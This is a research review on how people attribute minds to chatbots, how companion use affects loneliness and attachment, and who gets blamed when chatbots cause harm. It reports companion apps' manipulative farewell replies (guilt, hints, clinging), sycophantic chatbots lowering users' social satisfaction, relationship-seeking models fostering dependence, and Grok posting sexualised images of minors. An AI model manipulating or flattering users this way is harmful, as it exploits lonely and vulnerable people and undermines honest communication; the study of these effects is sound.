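Researchers can change a chatbot's voice, but they cannot assign someone an anxious personality. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) therefore had language models play the users. They simulated 23,400 conversations and measured how often the users' messages treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking "What do you think?" About 34% of the simulated users' messages did so.

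Telling the simulated user to be anxious about relationships raised the rate by 13.4 percentage points on average, and telling it to be outgoing raised it by 12.1. Telling the assistant to be sycophantic raised the rate at which it attributed a mind to itself by 15.2 points, but barely changed the simulated users' behavior.

These results come from simulated users, so they don't show how people behave. The effect of anxiety about relationships was 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and only 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did, so it depends heavily on the choice of model. The simulated users also didn't respond to the assistant's style, whereas the impressions of the 1,101 real people in the other experiment did change with the chatbot's behaviour. Yan and colleagues cite another project that ran the same kind of study on both real and simulated users and found that the AI's attributes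 mattered much more to the real ones. They warn against concluding from their result that a sycophantic assistant is safe. It is plausible that anxious or lonely people are more likely to see a mind in a chatbot, but this needs to be tested with people.

### Seeing a chatbot as humanlike and trusting it

The experiments that randomly assigned real people to versions of a chatbot support these effects within a single session:

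| Cue | What changed | What did not clearly change | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many humanlike behaviours together (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Seemed more humanlike | Trust not measured | 1,101 adults proficient in English |
| Humanlike design and sociable manner (Schimmelpfennig and colleagues) | Seemed more humanlike; people sent more messages | Perceived competence; trust | 2,400 people in six countries |
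| Computer-generated voice (Cohn and colleagues) | Seemed more humanlike; answers seemed more accurate | Overall trustworthiness | 2,165 American adults |
| "I" instead of "the system" (Cohn and colleagues) | Answers seemed more accurate on medicines, less so on careers | Humanlikeness; overall trustworthiness | The same 2,165 adults |

People who see a chatbot as more humanlike tend to trust it more. In the 2024 voice experiment, each extra point on the humanlikeness scale was associated with about 30% higher odds of a better trustworthiness rating. Some of this association is built into the measure, because the humanlikeness scale included a question about competence, and people have a reason to trust a system they think is competent. The voice also raised the humanlikeness score by less than a point. Even if seeing a chatbot as humanlike does cause trust, such a small rise would have increased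 trust only slightly, and the experiment could have missed the effect.

Perceived competence may explain why trust did not rise in the six-country experiment. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that humanlike features increase trust only when people also think the chatbot is capable and shares their goals, but they did not vary the chatbot's competence to test this. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,000 interactions. It found that competence predicted trust but not how humanlike the chatbot seemed, while warmth and cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) predicted both. So warmth could still matter for trust, perhaps more in personal conversations than in a chat about food.

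People can also trust a machine without seeing it as human. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies from 2003 to 2024 that compared artificial partners, such as chatbots and robots, with human partners who performed equally well. People saw the artificial partners as less competent and less likeable, and held them less responsible for outcomes. But when taking risks, people relied on artificial partners about as much as on humans. The evidence on how trustworthy people said the partners were was less clear. Removing a chatbot's name and voice might therefore make it seem less like a person without making people much more careful about what it tells them.

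## What weeks of use do to users' attachment and wellbeing

The experiments on names, voices and instructions measured people's reactions after only minutes. Attachment takes longer to form, and a chatbot that people enjoy on the first day may do them little good after a month. Several trials now follow people for weeks, long enough to measure loneliness, dependence and time spent with others. Their results matter for general-purpose chatbots as well as companion chatbots, which companies offer mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and most of that third had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT.

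### Short-term relief of loneliness

Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to one eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In one part of the research, 314 people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. The relief seemed to come from feeling heard.

Two longer trials found no such benefit. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a chatbot designed as a supportive friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking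 to a Chatbot*. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and at a follow-up four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

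These results are compatible if the relief wears off between conversations. Texting a fellow student was also a demanding comparison, because new students are unusually open to making friends and might befriend the person they text. Someone alone at three in the morning may have nobody to text, and an hour of relief is worth having even if no effect remains two weeks later.

### Voice, topic and time spent

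The best-known trial came from researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and also to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. They did not assign how long anyone talked beyond the minimum. These are some of the differences at the end of the trial, after adjusting for people's scores at the start:

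| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

Emotional dependence here means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it, and problematic use means compulsive use that does harm. The differences are small. Loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 4, so a difference of 0.04 is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. People who heard a voice in this trial became slightly less dependent than those who typed, even though a voice made a chatbot seem more humanlike in the experiments by Cohn and colleagues.

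Even the comparisons between voice and text are not purely experimental, because Fang and colleagues also adjusted them for the time people spent, which the assignment had affected. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive one. Six minutes a day was ordinary with the expressive voice, but someone who typed for that long may have been unusually keen, so comparing the two may mean comparing different sorts of people.

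People who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less, but this is only a correlation. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which doesn't account for what happened to them during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier, go out less and talk to ChatGPT more. The data would look the same as if ChatGPT had caused the loneliness.

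Loneliness fell slightly overall, and so did socialising. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

### Chatbots tuned to seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, who worked with the UK AI Security Institute, directly varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot's replies were. They ran a four-week trial with Llama-3.1-70B between April and June 2025, using the same kind of steering that Lu and colleagues used on the assistant persona. A number, λ, set the direction and strength of the steering. At λ = +1, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and expressed interest in its bond with the user, while at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The other three versions had λ at −0.5, 0 and +0.5.

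Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and gave half of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end.

After one conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the impersonal versions (λ below 0) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the impersonal ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the impersonal ones.

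Attachment, by contrast, grew. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. This sadness increased over the month for every version, but it averaged 6 points higher and grew faster for the relationship-seeking ones. People who had used those versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

None of this made people noticeably better or worse off. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between users of the friendly and impersonal versions (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which covered loneliness and social ties, differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). The trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect of the chatbot's manner. It could not rule out a larger effect of chatbot use in general, because everyone in the trial used one.

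The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who argued about policy. The gap seems to reflect a small benefit from discussing policy rather than harm from confiding in a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues had a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once. Compared with them, people who spent the month on personal topics were no worse off, while the policy group was slightly better off. Personal conversations may have taken up time that people could have spent better on a livelier subject. This is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the single conversation or the month.

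### Why liking and benefit diverge

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but someone can keep checking a phone without enjoying it. Wellbeing differs from both because it depends on what the activity changes in the rest of a person's life and what it replaces. A sympathetic reply can lift someone's mood tonight without changing anything else in their life. In this trial, the relationship-seeking versions lifted mood by 2.5 points more than the impersonal ones, but the lift shrank over the weeks.

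This is a problem for training on users' preferences. Companies typically collect those preferences from single conversations, and the friendly versions' lead in the trial was 11 points at that stage but only 4 later. A reward model trained on such ratings will overestimate how much people will like a friendly manner a month later, and the ratings don't measure wellbeing at all. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28. In the trial, attachment peaked at 0.5 and was lower at 1, where the model's friendliness began to put people off.

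Kirk and colleagues also describe signs of dependency. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking versions produced one extra such person for every 23 who used them, or one for every 11 among people who also discussed personal matters. But the study measured wanting by the weekly rating of sadness, which rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Being sorry that a pleasant routine is over is far from clinical dependence. The steering also made the model more sycophantic, so agreement may have contributed to the attachment as much as warmth did.

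### Three weeks of agreement and two weeks without AI

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tested the effects of a chatbot's agreement while keeping its tone constant. A three-week trial in early 2026 divided 1,364 Americans into four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o (the November 2024 release), and the fourth had none.

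People who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 standard deviations). In a random pair with one person from each group, the neutral chatbot's user would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. The two groups spent equal time with other people and did not differ in mood. The comparison between the chatbot and real relationships seemed to matter, since people were less satisfied when the chatbot made them feel nearly as well understood as their friends and family did. Because the reported difference is between two chatbots, it could also mean that the neutral one raised satisfaction.

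People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the three weeks, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' trial that feeling faded, so users don't always habituate. The sycophantic chatbot agreed with people about their own dilemmas, and that may not grow stale as quickly as jokes and claims to have feelings.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day between May and July 2026. A browser extension blocked the most popular assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also met more people in person. Their mood and general wellbeing did not improve significantly. Two weeks after the trial, when participants were free to use AI again, the difference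 in loneliness between the groups was 0.16 standard deviations.

Attachment can't explain much of this, because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some reported asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. An impersonal chatbot might have the same effect if it saves people from asking each other for help. The benefit was also no greater for participants who had used AI for longer each day. If time spent with the chatbot made heavy users lonely, they should have gained the most from stopping. The benefit was greater, however, for those with older accounts.

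However, participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. The one-day group also had a higher dropout rate, with 74% completing the final survey compared with 86% of the two-week group. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that the people most attached to it might well have refused.

### Surveys over a year

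No trial has lasted a year, so evidence on longer use comes from surveys of people who chose how much to use a chatbot. That choice can make a helpful product look harmful. Suppose that people with few friends score 3 for loneliness and everyone else scores 2, and that 60% of heavy users but only 20% of light users have few friends. If heavy use lowered each heavy user's score by 0.2 points, heavy users would still average 2.4, compared with 2.2 for light users.

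Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers check which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

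Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who remained heavily engaged had lower wellbeing, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the link to these users spending less time with people in person. But they estimated this indirect effect at only about 0.02 standard deviations. They also measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with wellbeing, so they can't tell whether seeing people less lowered users' wellbeing or unhappy users went out less and chatted more.

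Another problem is that 63% of participants did not return. People who started with lower wellbeing or had used the chatbot less intensively were more likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully make up for what they don't know about the people who dropped out.

Averages can also hide people who fare much worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. This may again be self-selection, but a trial of the general population would also include few of these people.

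### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants took extra time to say goodbye to their chatbot. People also say goodbye to chatbots outside experiments. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three chat datasets, and more often in longer conversations. A company that earns money from users' attention has a reason to make leaving difficult.

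They then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.ai at 26.5%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at something the user would miss and writing as if the companion had grabbed the user by the arm. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

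The test can't show whether the companies intended this. The companions may have been playing a stock role, as Bing did when it told a user it loved them. But Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies, and the others presumably could too.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. People stayed for 16 seconds on average after the companion replied with an ordinary goodbye, and for between 42 and 98 seconds after a manipulative reply, depending on the tactic. The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing."

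Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, while the other tactics made some people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. People repeated that they were leaving in three quarters of these conversations and were polite about it in 43%. In a second experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15.

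The abstract reports up to 14 times more engagement, but the longest average delay was under a minute and a half. The participants also hadn't chosen when to leave, and people who had somewhere to be would probably be harder to delay. The delay could matter more if it happened every night, but the experiments covered only one conversation per person. In a further experiment, people who read the needy or coercive replies were more inclined to stop using the app, but those who read the hint were not. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulative replies would therefore tend to miss the hint, which was the most effective.

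### Losing a familiar chatbot

When a company abruptly changes a chatbot, researchers get something like a natural experiment, because users don't choose the timing. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), the company responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere. Many users reacted as if they had lost a partner. The paper proposes that they experienced "identity discontinuity", a sense that the companion was no longer the same individual.

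*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research showing that the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the change. Self-selection among Replika users can't easily explain such a sudden fivefold rise. But the share was still small, and a few very distressed people can write many posts.

Something similar happened with ChatGPT in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o and called the new model cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, then ended API access in February 2026. In both cases, users had grown used to a chatbot's manner, but Replika removed a feature its users had paid for, while OpenAI withdrew a model it had itself criticised for sycophancy.

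Not all the protest was about attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found signs of a relationship with the model in 402 of them, or 27%. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o, or objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a lost "friend of my heart", and an English-speaking user who complained that the new version contradicted itself. The posts came from people who cared enough to write, so the 27% figure can't be used to estimate the share of all ChatGPT users who were attached.

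It is also unclear what the attached users missed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested whether the later models were less empathetic and found that they were not. If that is right, users may have been missing familiar habits of phrasing, or GPT-4o's readiness to agree with them. In the second case, correcting a chatbot's sycophancy could take away what its most attached users value. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the harm from such a loss may depend on how the company makes the change. Replika's users had no warning, and *Alignment Is Not Enough* argues that companies should offer support before they alter a companion's personality.

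## Whom people blame when a chatbot causes harm

Replika's users knew which company had changed their companion. Blame is harder to assign after a dangerous reply, because nobody at the company wrote it and the user's own messages helped produce it. Critics of humanlike design worry that people will blame the chatbot instead of the company. Several experiments are relevant to this worry, but few test it directly.

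Causing harm, being to blame for it and being answerable for putting it right are different things. Suppose the woman in the earlier example gets her goodbye letter, and it turns out to be a suicide note. The chatbot's reply is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Someone is to blame only if they knew or should have known about the danger and could have acted differently. The company is answerable if it has to explain the failure, compensate the family and fix the product. It can be answerable even if no employee was at fault, much as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody expected.

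### Arguments about misplaced blame

The philosopher Adriana Placani argued in 2024 that anthropomorphism distorts moral judgements, including those about responsibility. Roughly, the argument is that someone is normally responsible for an act only if they understand it and could have chosen otherwise. People who describe a chatbot as deciding, lying or feeling sorry credit it with these abilities, so it starts to look like a suitable target for blame. They may then overlook the people who trained and released it.

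Another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. A manufacturer can usually predict what an ordinary machine will do, so it is fair to blame the manufacturer if the machine turns out to be dangerous. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control, and Matthias argued that it would be unfair to blame either of them for it. Blaming the machine makes no sense either, so there is nobody who can fairly be blamed.

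Chatbots fit this description only in part. OpenAI did not choose any particular flattering reply that GPT-4o wrote in April 2025. But a company can foresee a type of harm without knowing which replies will cause it or which users it will affect. Once OpenAI knew that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, it could expect some distressed users to get bad replies.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned that people would blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the human closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers. With a chatbot, that human is usually the user, or perhaps a parent who did not notice what a child was typing.

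Matthias's argument is about whom it would be fair to blame, so no survey can refute it. Placani and Elish also make claims about how people actually assign blame, and experiments can test those claims.

### Blame for the machine and blame for the company

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people read a short invented story and rate the characters. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, had 513 American adults read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't. Then either a dry season made many people ill, or heavy rain prevented any harm.

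Participants judged the act about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. They blamed the company about as much as the human, but blamed the robot less than either when people fell ill. Oddly, they also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. This difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't.

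Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, people would resist shifting blame to machines when it matters most. But the experiment can't confirm this because participants rated only the robot, Jarvis. The story also mentioned the farming company Jarvis worked for, and asking participants about it would have shown whether they blamed the company instead.

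In three studies reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 1,153 people read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant or gave a hospital patient low priority. They rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the system, its developer, and the firm or hospital that had deployed it (called the "user" in the paper) deserved.

Participants blamed the developer more when the system gave a discriminatory reason, such as the applicant's sex, and they blamed the hospital more when the patient died. Discrimination had almost no effect on how much they blamed the system. Their blame of the system depended most on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those who cited the machine's role when explaining their ratings blamed it 1.8 points more than others did, after adjusting for the other reasons they gave. They also blamed the developer 0.3 points more,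 and blamed the deploying organisation about the same amount.

This is evidence against the idea that blaming the machine protects the company, but it is only a correlation. People who tend to blame everybody more could produce this pattern even if blaming the machine did draw some blame away from the developer. However, in the second study, participants who mentioned the developer or the hospital when explaining their view of the machine blamed both slightly more than other participants did. A story that leaves the company out might therefore reduce its share of the blame.

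Lima and colleagues tried to run a better test of whether people blame a developer less when a system seems more autonomous. They told some participants that the system had learned to make decisions without explicit rules from its developer. But this hardly changed how autonomous the system seemed, so the researchers couldn't check the effect on blame.

They also asked how responsible each party was for making sure the decision was correct, which is closer to answerability than to blame. In the first study, the system averaged 2.7 out of 6, its developer 4.1 and the firm using it 4.0. The later studies found a similar gap. So people may blame a machine for a bad decision while still expecting humans to prevent such decisions.

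### A harmless request and a harmful method

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, measured cause and blame separately, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In their basic story, a man asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides to do this by hacking hundreds of bank accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI at 80 for causing the losses and 78 for blame, and the man at 42 and 45.

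Other participants read versions in which Brown explicitly told the AI to break into the accounts, or in which the developer also had a part. These are the average blame ratings:

| Version of the story | AI | Brown | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking | 47 | 87 | not mentioned |
| Brown asks only for money | 74 | 50 | not mentioned |
| Brown orders the hacking; developer ignored a known danger | 49 | 88 | 78 |
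| Brown asks only for money; developer tested too little | 68 | 36 | 82 |

People blamed the AI more when it chose the method itself, but they still judged humans more harshly for the same conduct. When the roles were reversed, the AI asked for money and Brown decided to hack the accounts. Brown's blame was 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same decision.

The two versions with a developer come closest to testing whether blaming the machine reduces blame for the company. Participants blamed the AI 19 points more when it hacked the accounts on its own than when Brown ordered the hacking, but they blamed the developer no less. However, the developer's conduct also differed, since in the version where Brown gave the order it had found the danger in testing and released the system anyway, while in the other it had failed to test properly. A cleaner experiment would keep the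 developer's conduct the same and vary only how independent or humanlike the AI seemed.

Carro and Lagnado also report that mentioning the developer significantly reduced blame for Brown in the harmless-request story, but not for the AI. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because blame for the AI also fell by about 5 points, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. The version without a developer also stated that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign. His blame was already down to 45 in the basic story, which left out the campaign.

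The last version in the table is also a small test of the moral crumple zone. Brown went grocery shopping while the AI was working, although the developer expected users to supervise it continuously. Participants still blamed him the least of the three. They might have blamed him more if the story hadn't added that, according to experts, proper testing could have anticipated the failure.

In both Lima and colleagues' studies and these, participants rated each party on its own scale, so they could blame everyone. The ratings in the last row of the table add up to 186. A jury dividing damages has to split a fixed total, and a headline may have room for only one name. Blaming the machine might reduce the blame on the company more in those situations than in a survey.

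When one AI causes harm, people can also come to think worse of others. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, had people read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. Participants thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but not of humans in general when it was a named human. A company's careless product might therefore also damage the reputations of more careful competitors. Manoli and colleagues did not ask about companies, though they cite research in which people blamed the firms that deployed service robots more than the robots themselves.

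### Apologies from chatbots

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology, in which the person apologising accepts responsibility, has the standing to take the blame and commits to doing better. A chatbot can easily generate the right words, but it cannot keep the commitment because only the company can retrain the model or change its instructions.

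Ashktorab and colleagues showed 162 people fictional conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake. In one, it suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who had said she liked solving problems. In the others, it made up a reference or gave a confusing reservation time. Participants compared three kinds of apology in pairs: a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation of the error, and an expression of sympathy. They preferred the explanation overall, but for the sexist career advice they preferred sympathy. The explanation for that advice referred to stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, which some participants took as an excuse.

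The participants mostly doubted that a chatbot could be responsible for anything. They gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7 when asked how far chatbots control their actions and are responsible for them. They described chatbots as mere programs in about 39% of their comments, pointed to the humans who make or use chatbots in 31%, and mentioned chatbots' lack of consciousness or emotions in 30%. A few people gave high ratings, including one who wrote that we should treat AI "with respect".

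Many participants were therefore choosing the best apology from something they thought could not be responsible. This can be consistent, because an explanation of an error can be useful whoever provides it. But the experiment had no version without an apology and none in which the company apologised, so it can't show whether a chatbot's apology makes people less likely to expect one from the company.

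### Reports that Grok apologised

On 28 December 2025, at a user's request, Grok generated a sexualised image of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16 and posted it on X. A few days later, Grok's account posted a statement of deep regret that described "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Many news organisations reported this as an apology by Grok. User Mag's *is anyone going to take accountability* names Newsweek, The Guardian and several local CBS stations among them.

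Grok generated its apology for sexualized images of children because a user asked for one. According to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026), xAI had not posted the statement and had made no comment for days. A later Ars Technica article, *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images*, adds that the user had requested a "heartfelt apology note". Within 24 hours of that note, Grok also produced a defiant post telling critics to deal with it, because another user had prompted it to. Neither post is evidence of what anyone at xAI thought. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) also objects that Grok generated an apology only because someone asked for one.

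The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* begins by reporting that Grok "apologized this week after generating and sharing a sexualized image" of two girls. The sentence could instead make the company its subject: "xAI gave no explanation this week after its chatbot, Grok, generated a sexualised image of two girls and posted it on X." A second sentence could add that Grok had produced an apology at a user's request, a detail The Hill includes in its next paragraph.

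Unlike the original sentence, the new version names the company that ran the product and says that nobody there had explained what happened. xAI had, however, published an explanation after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. Some reports suggested that a fix was under way. According to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, CNBC reported that Grok "said it was 'urgently fixing'" the problem, although xAI had not confirmed any fix. Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that at the peak that January, people used Grok thousands of times an hour to undress others in pictures without their consent. The tool was still operating in the United States on 19 January.

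It is less clear whether the headlines changed whom readers blamed. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* describes users who replied to the statement that the developers were to blame and that an AI can't feel regret. People who reply may be unusually sceptical, however. None of the experiments above varied the wording of a news report, but researchers could test its effect cheaply by giving randomly chosen readers one of the two sentences and asking how much they blame xAI.

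### Mental language as shorthand

Many people would say that describing machines in mental terms is usually harmless shorthand. Someone who complains that a phone "wants" charging again has not mistaken it for a person. Freire and colleagues discuss a more systematic version of this habit, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance", where people treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals because this helps them predict what it will do. They also point out that a verb such as "says" presents a chatbot as a speaker, but they are cautious about treating grammar as a cause of anthropomorphism.

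Stuart and Kneer tested whether people mean such language literally. After the questions about blame, they asked participants how far they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it (in quotation marks), had information about it or was aware of it. Participants did not prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot, as they should have if "knew" were just shorthand. But half of them had read that Jarvis knew, so they may just have been repeating the story.

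The same experiment gives Placani's argument some support. When the robot knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants thought it knew less than the human did and also blamed it less. What people believe about a machine's mind may therefore affect how much they blame it. Participants could also have decided first that someone else was to blame, and played down what the robot knew as a result.

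Naming a chatbot as the one speaking or acting is harmless shorthand when it hides nobody the reader needs to know about, as in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". "Grok apologised" is a problem because it implies that someone has accepted responsibility and will try to prevent a repeat. Verbs such as "promised" and "is fixing" have the same problem when only the company can keep the promise or make the repair.

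### From invented stories to real harm

Participants in these experiments are told facts that people in a real case would argue about, such as that the AI hacked the accounts and that better testing could have anticipated it. After a suicide or a psychotic episode, it may be impossible to tell whether the person would have come to harm without the chatbot, and the company can argue that they would have.

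The AI systems in the stories also cause the harm directly, by hacking a bank or turning away a patient. A chatbot more often contributes to harm by writing to someone who then acts, and that person may also be the victim. None of these experiments involved a chatbot that had acted as the victim's friend for months. A user who loved the chatbot might excuse it and blame the company, or might feel betrayed by it. A grieving parent might assign blame differently from both the user and a survey participant.

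Most of the participants were British or American adults who spent a few minutes on a questionnaire, and nothing depended on their answers, whereas a juror may hear days of evidence from both sides, including internal messages about what the company knew. A single sentence about inadequate testing, with no lawyer to dispute it for the developer, was enough to make the developer the most blamed party in Carro and Lagnado's story.

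## How courts and lawmakers assign responsibility

Courts can hold only people or organisations liable, although survey participants can blame the chatbot itself. The best-known ruling on this point involved Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It suggested that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow that, and the airline refused to pay.

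In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024). The airline had denied liability for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot", without explaining why. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) quotes the tribunal as writing that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, a suggestion it called remarkable. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The separate-entity argument was the tribunal's interpretation of Air Canada's position, though people often retell the case as if the airline had openly argued that its chatbot was a legal person.

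Moffatt won his claim against Air Canada for negligent misrepresentation. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the airline owed him a duty of care and negligently gave him untrue or misleading information through its chatbot, and he relied on that information and lost money. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt's loss was also unusually easy to prove, while someone harmed by months of sympathetic conversation may have no single false statement to point to.

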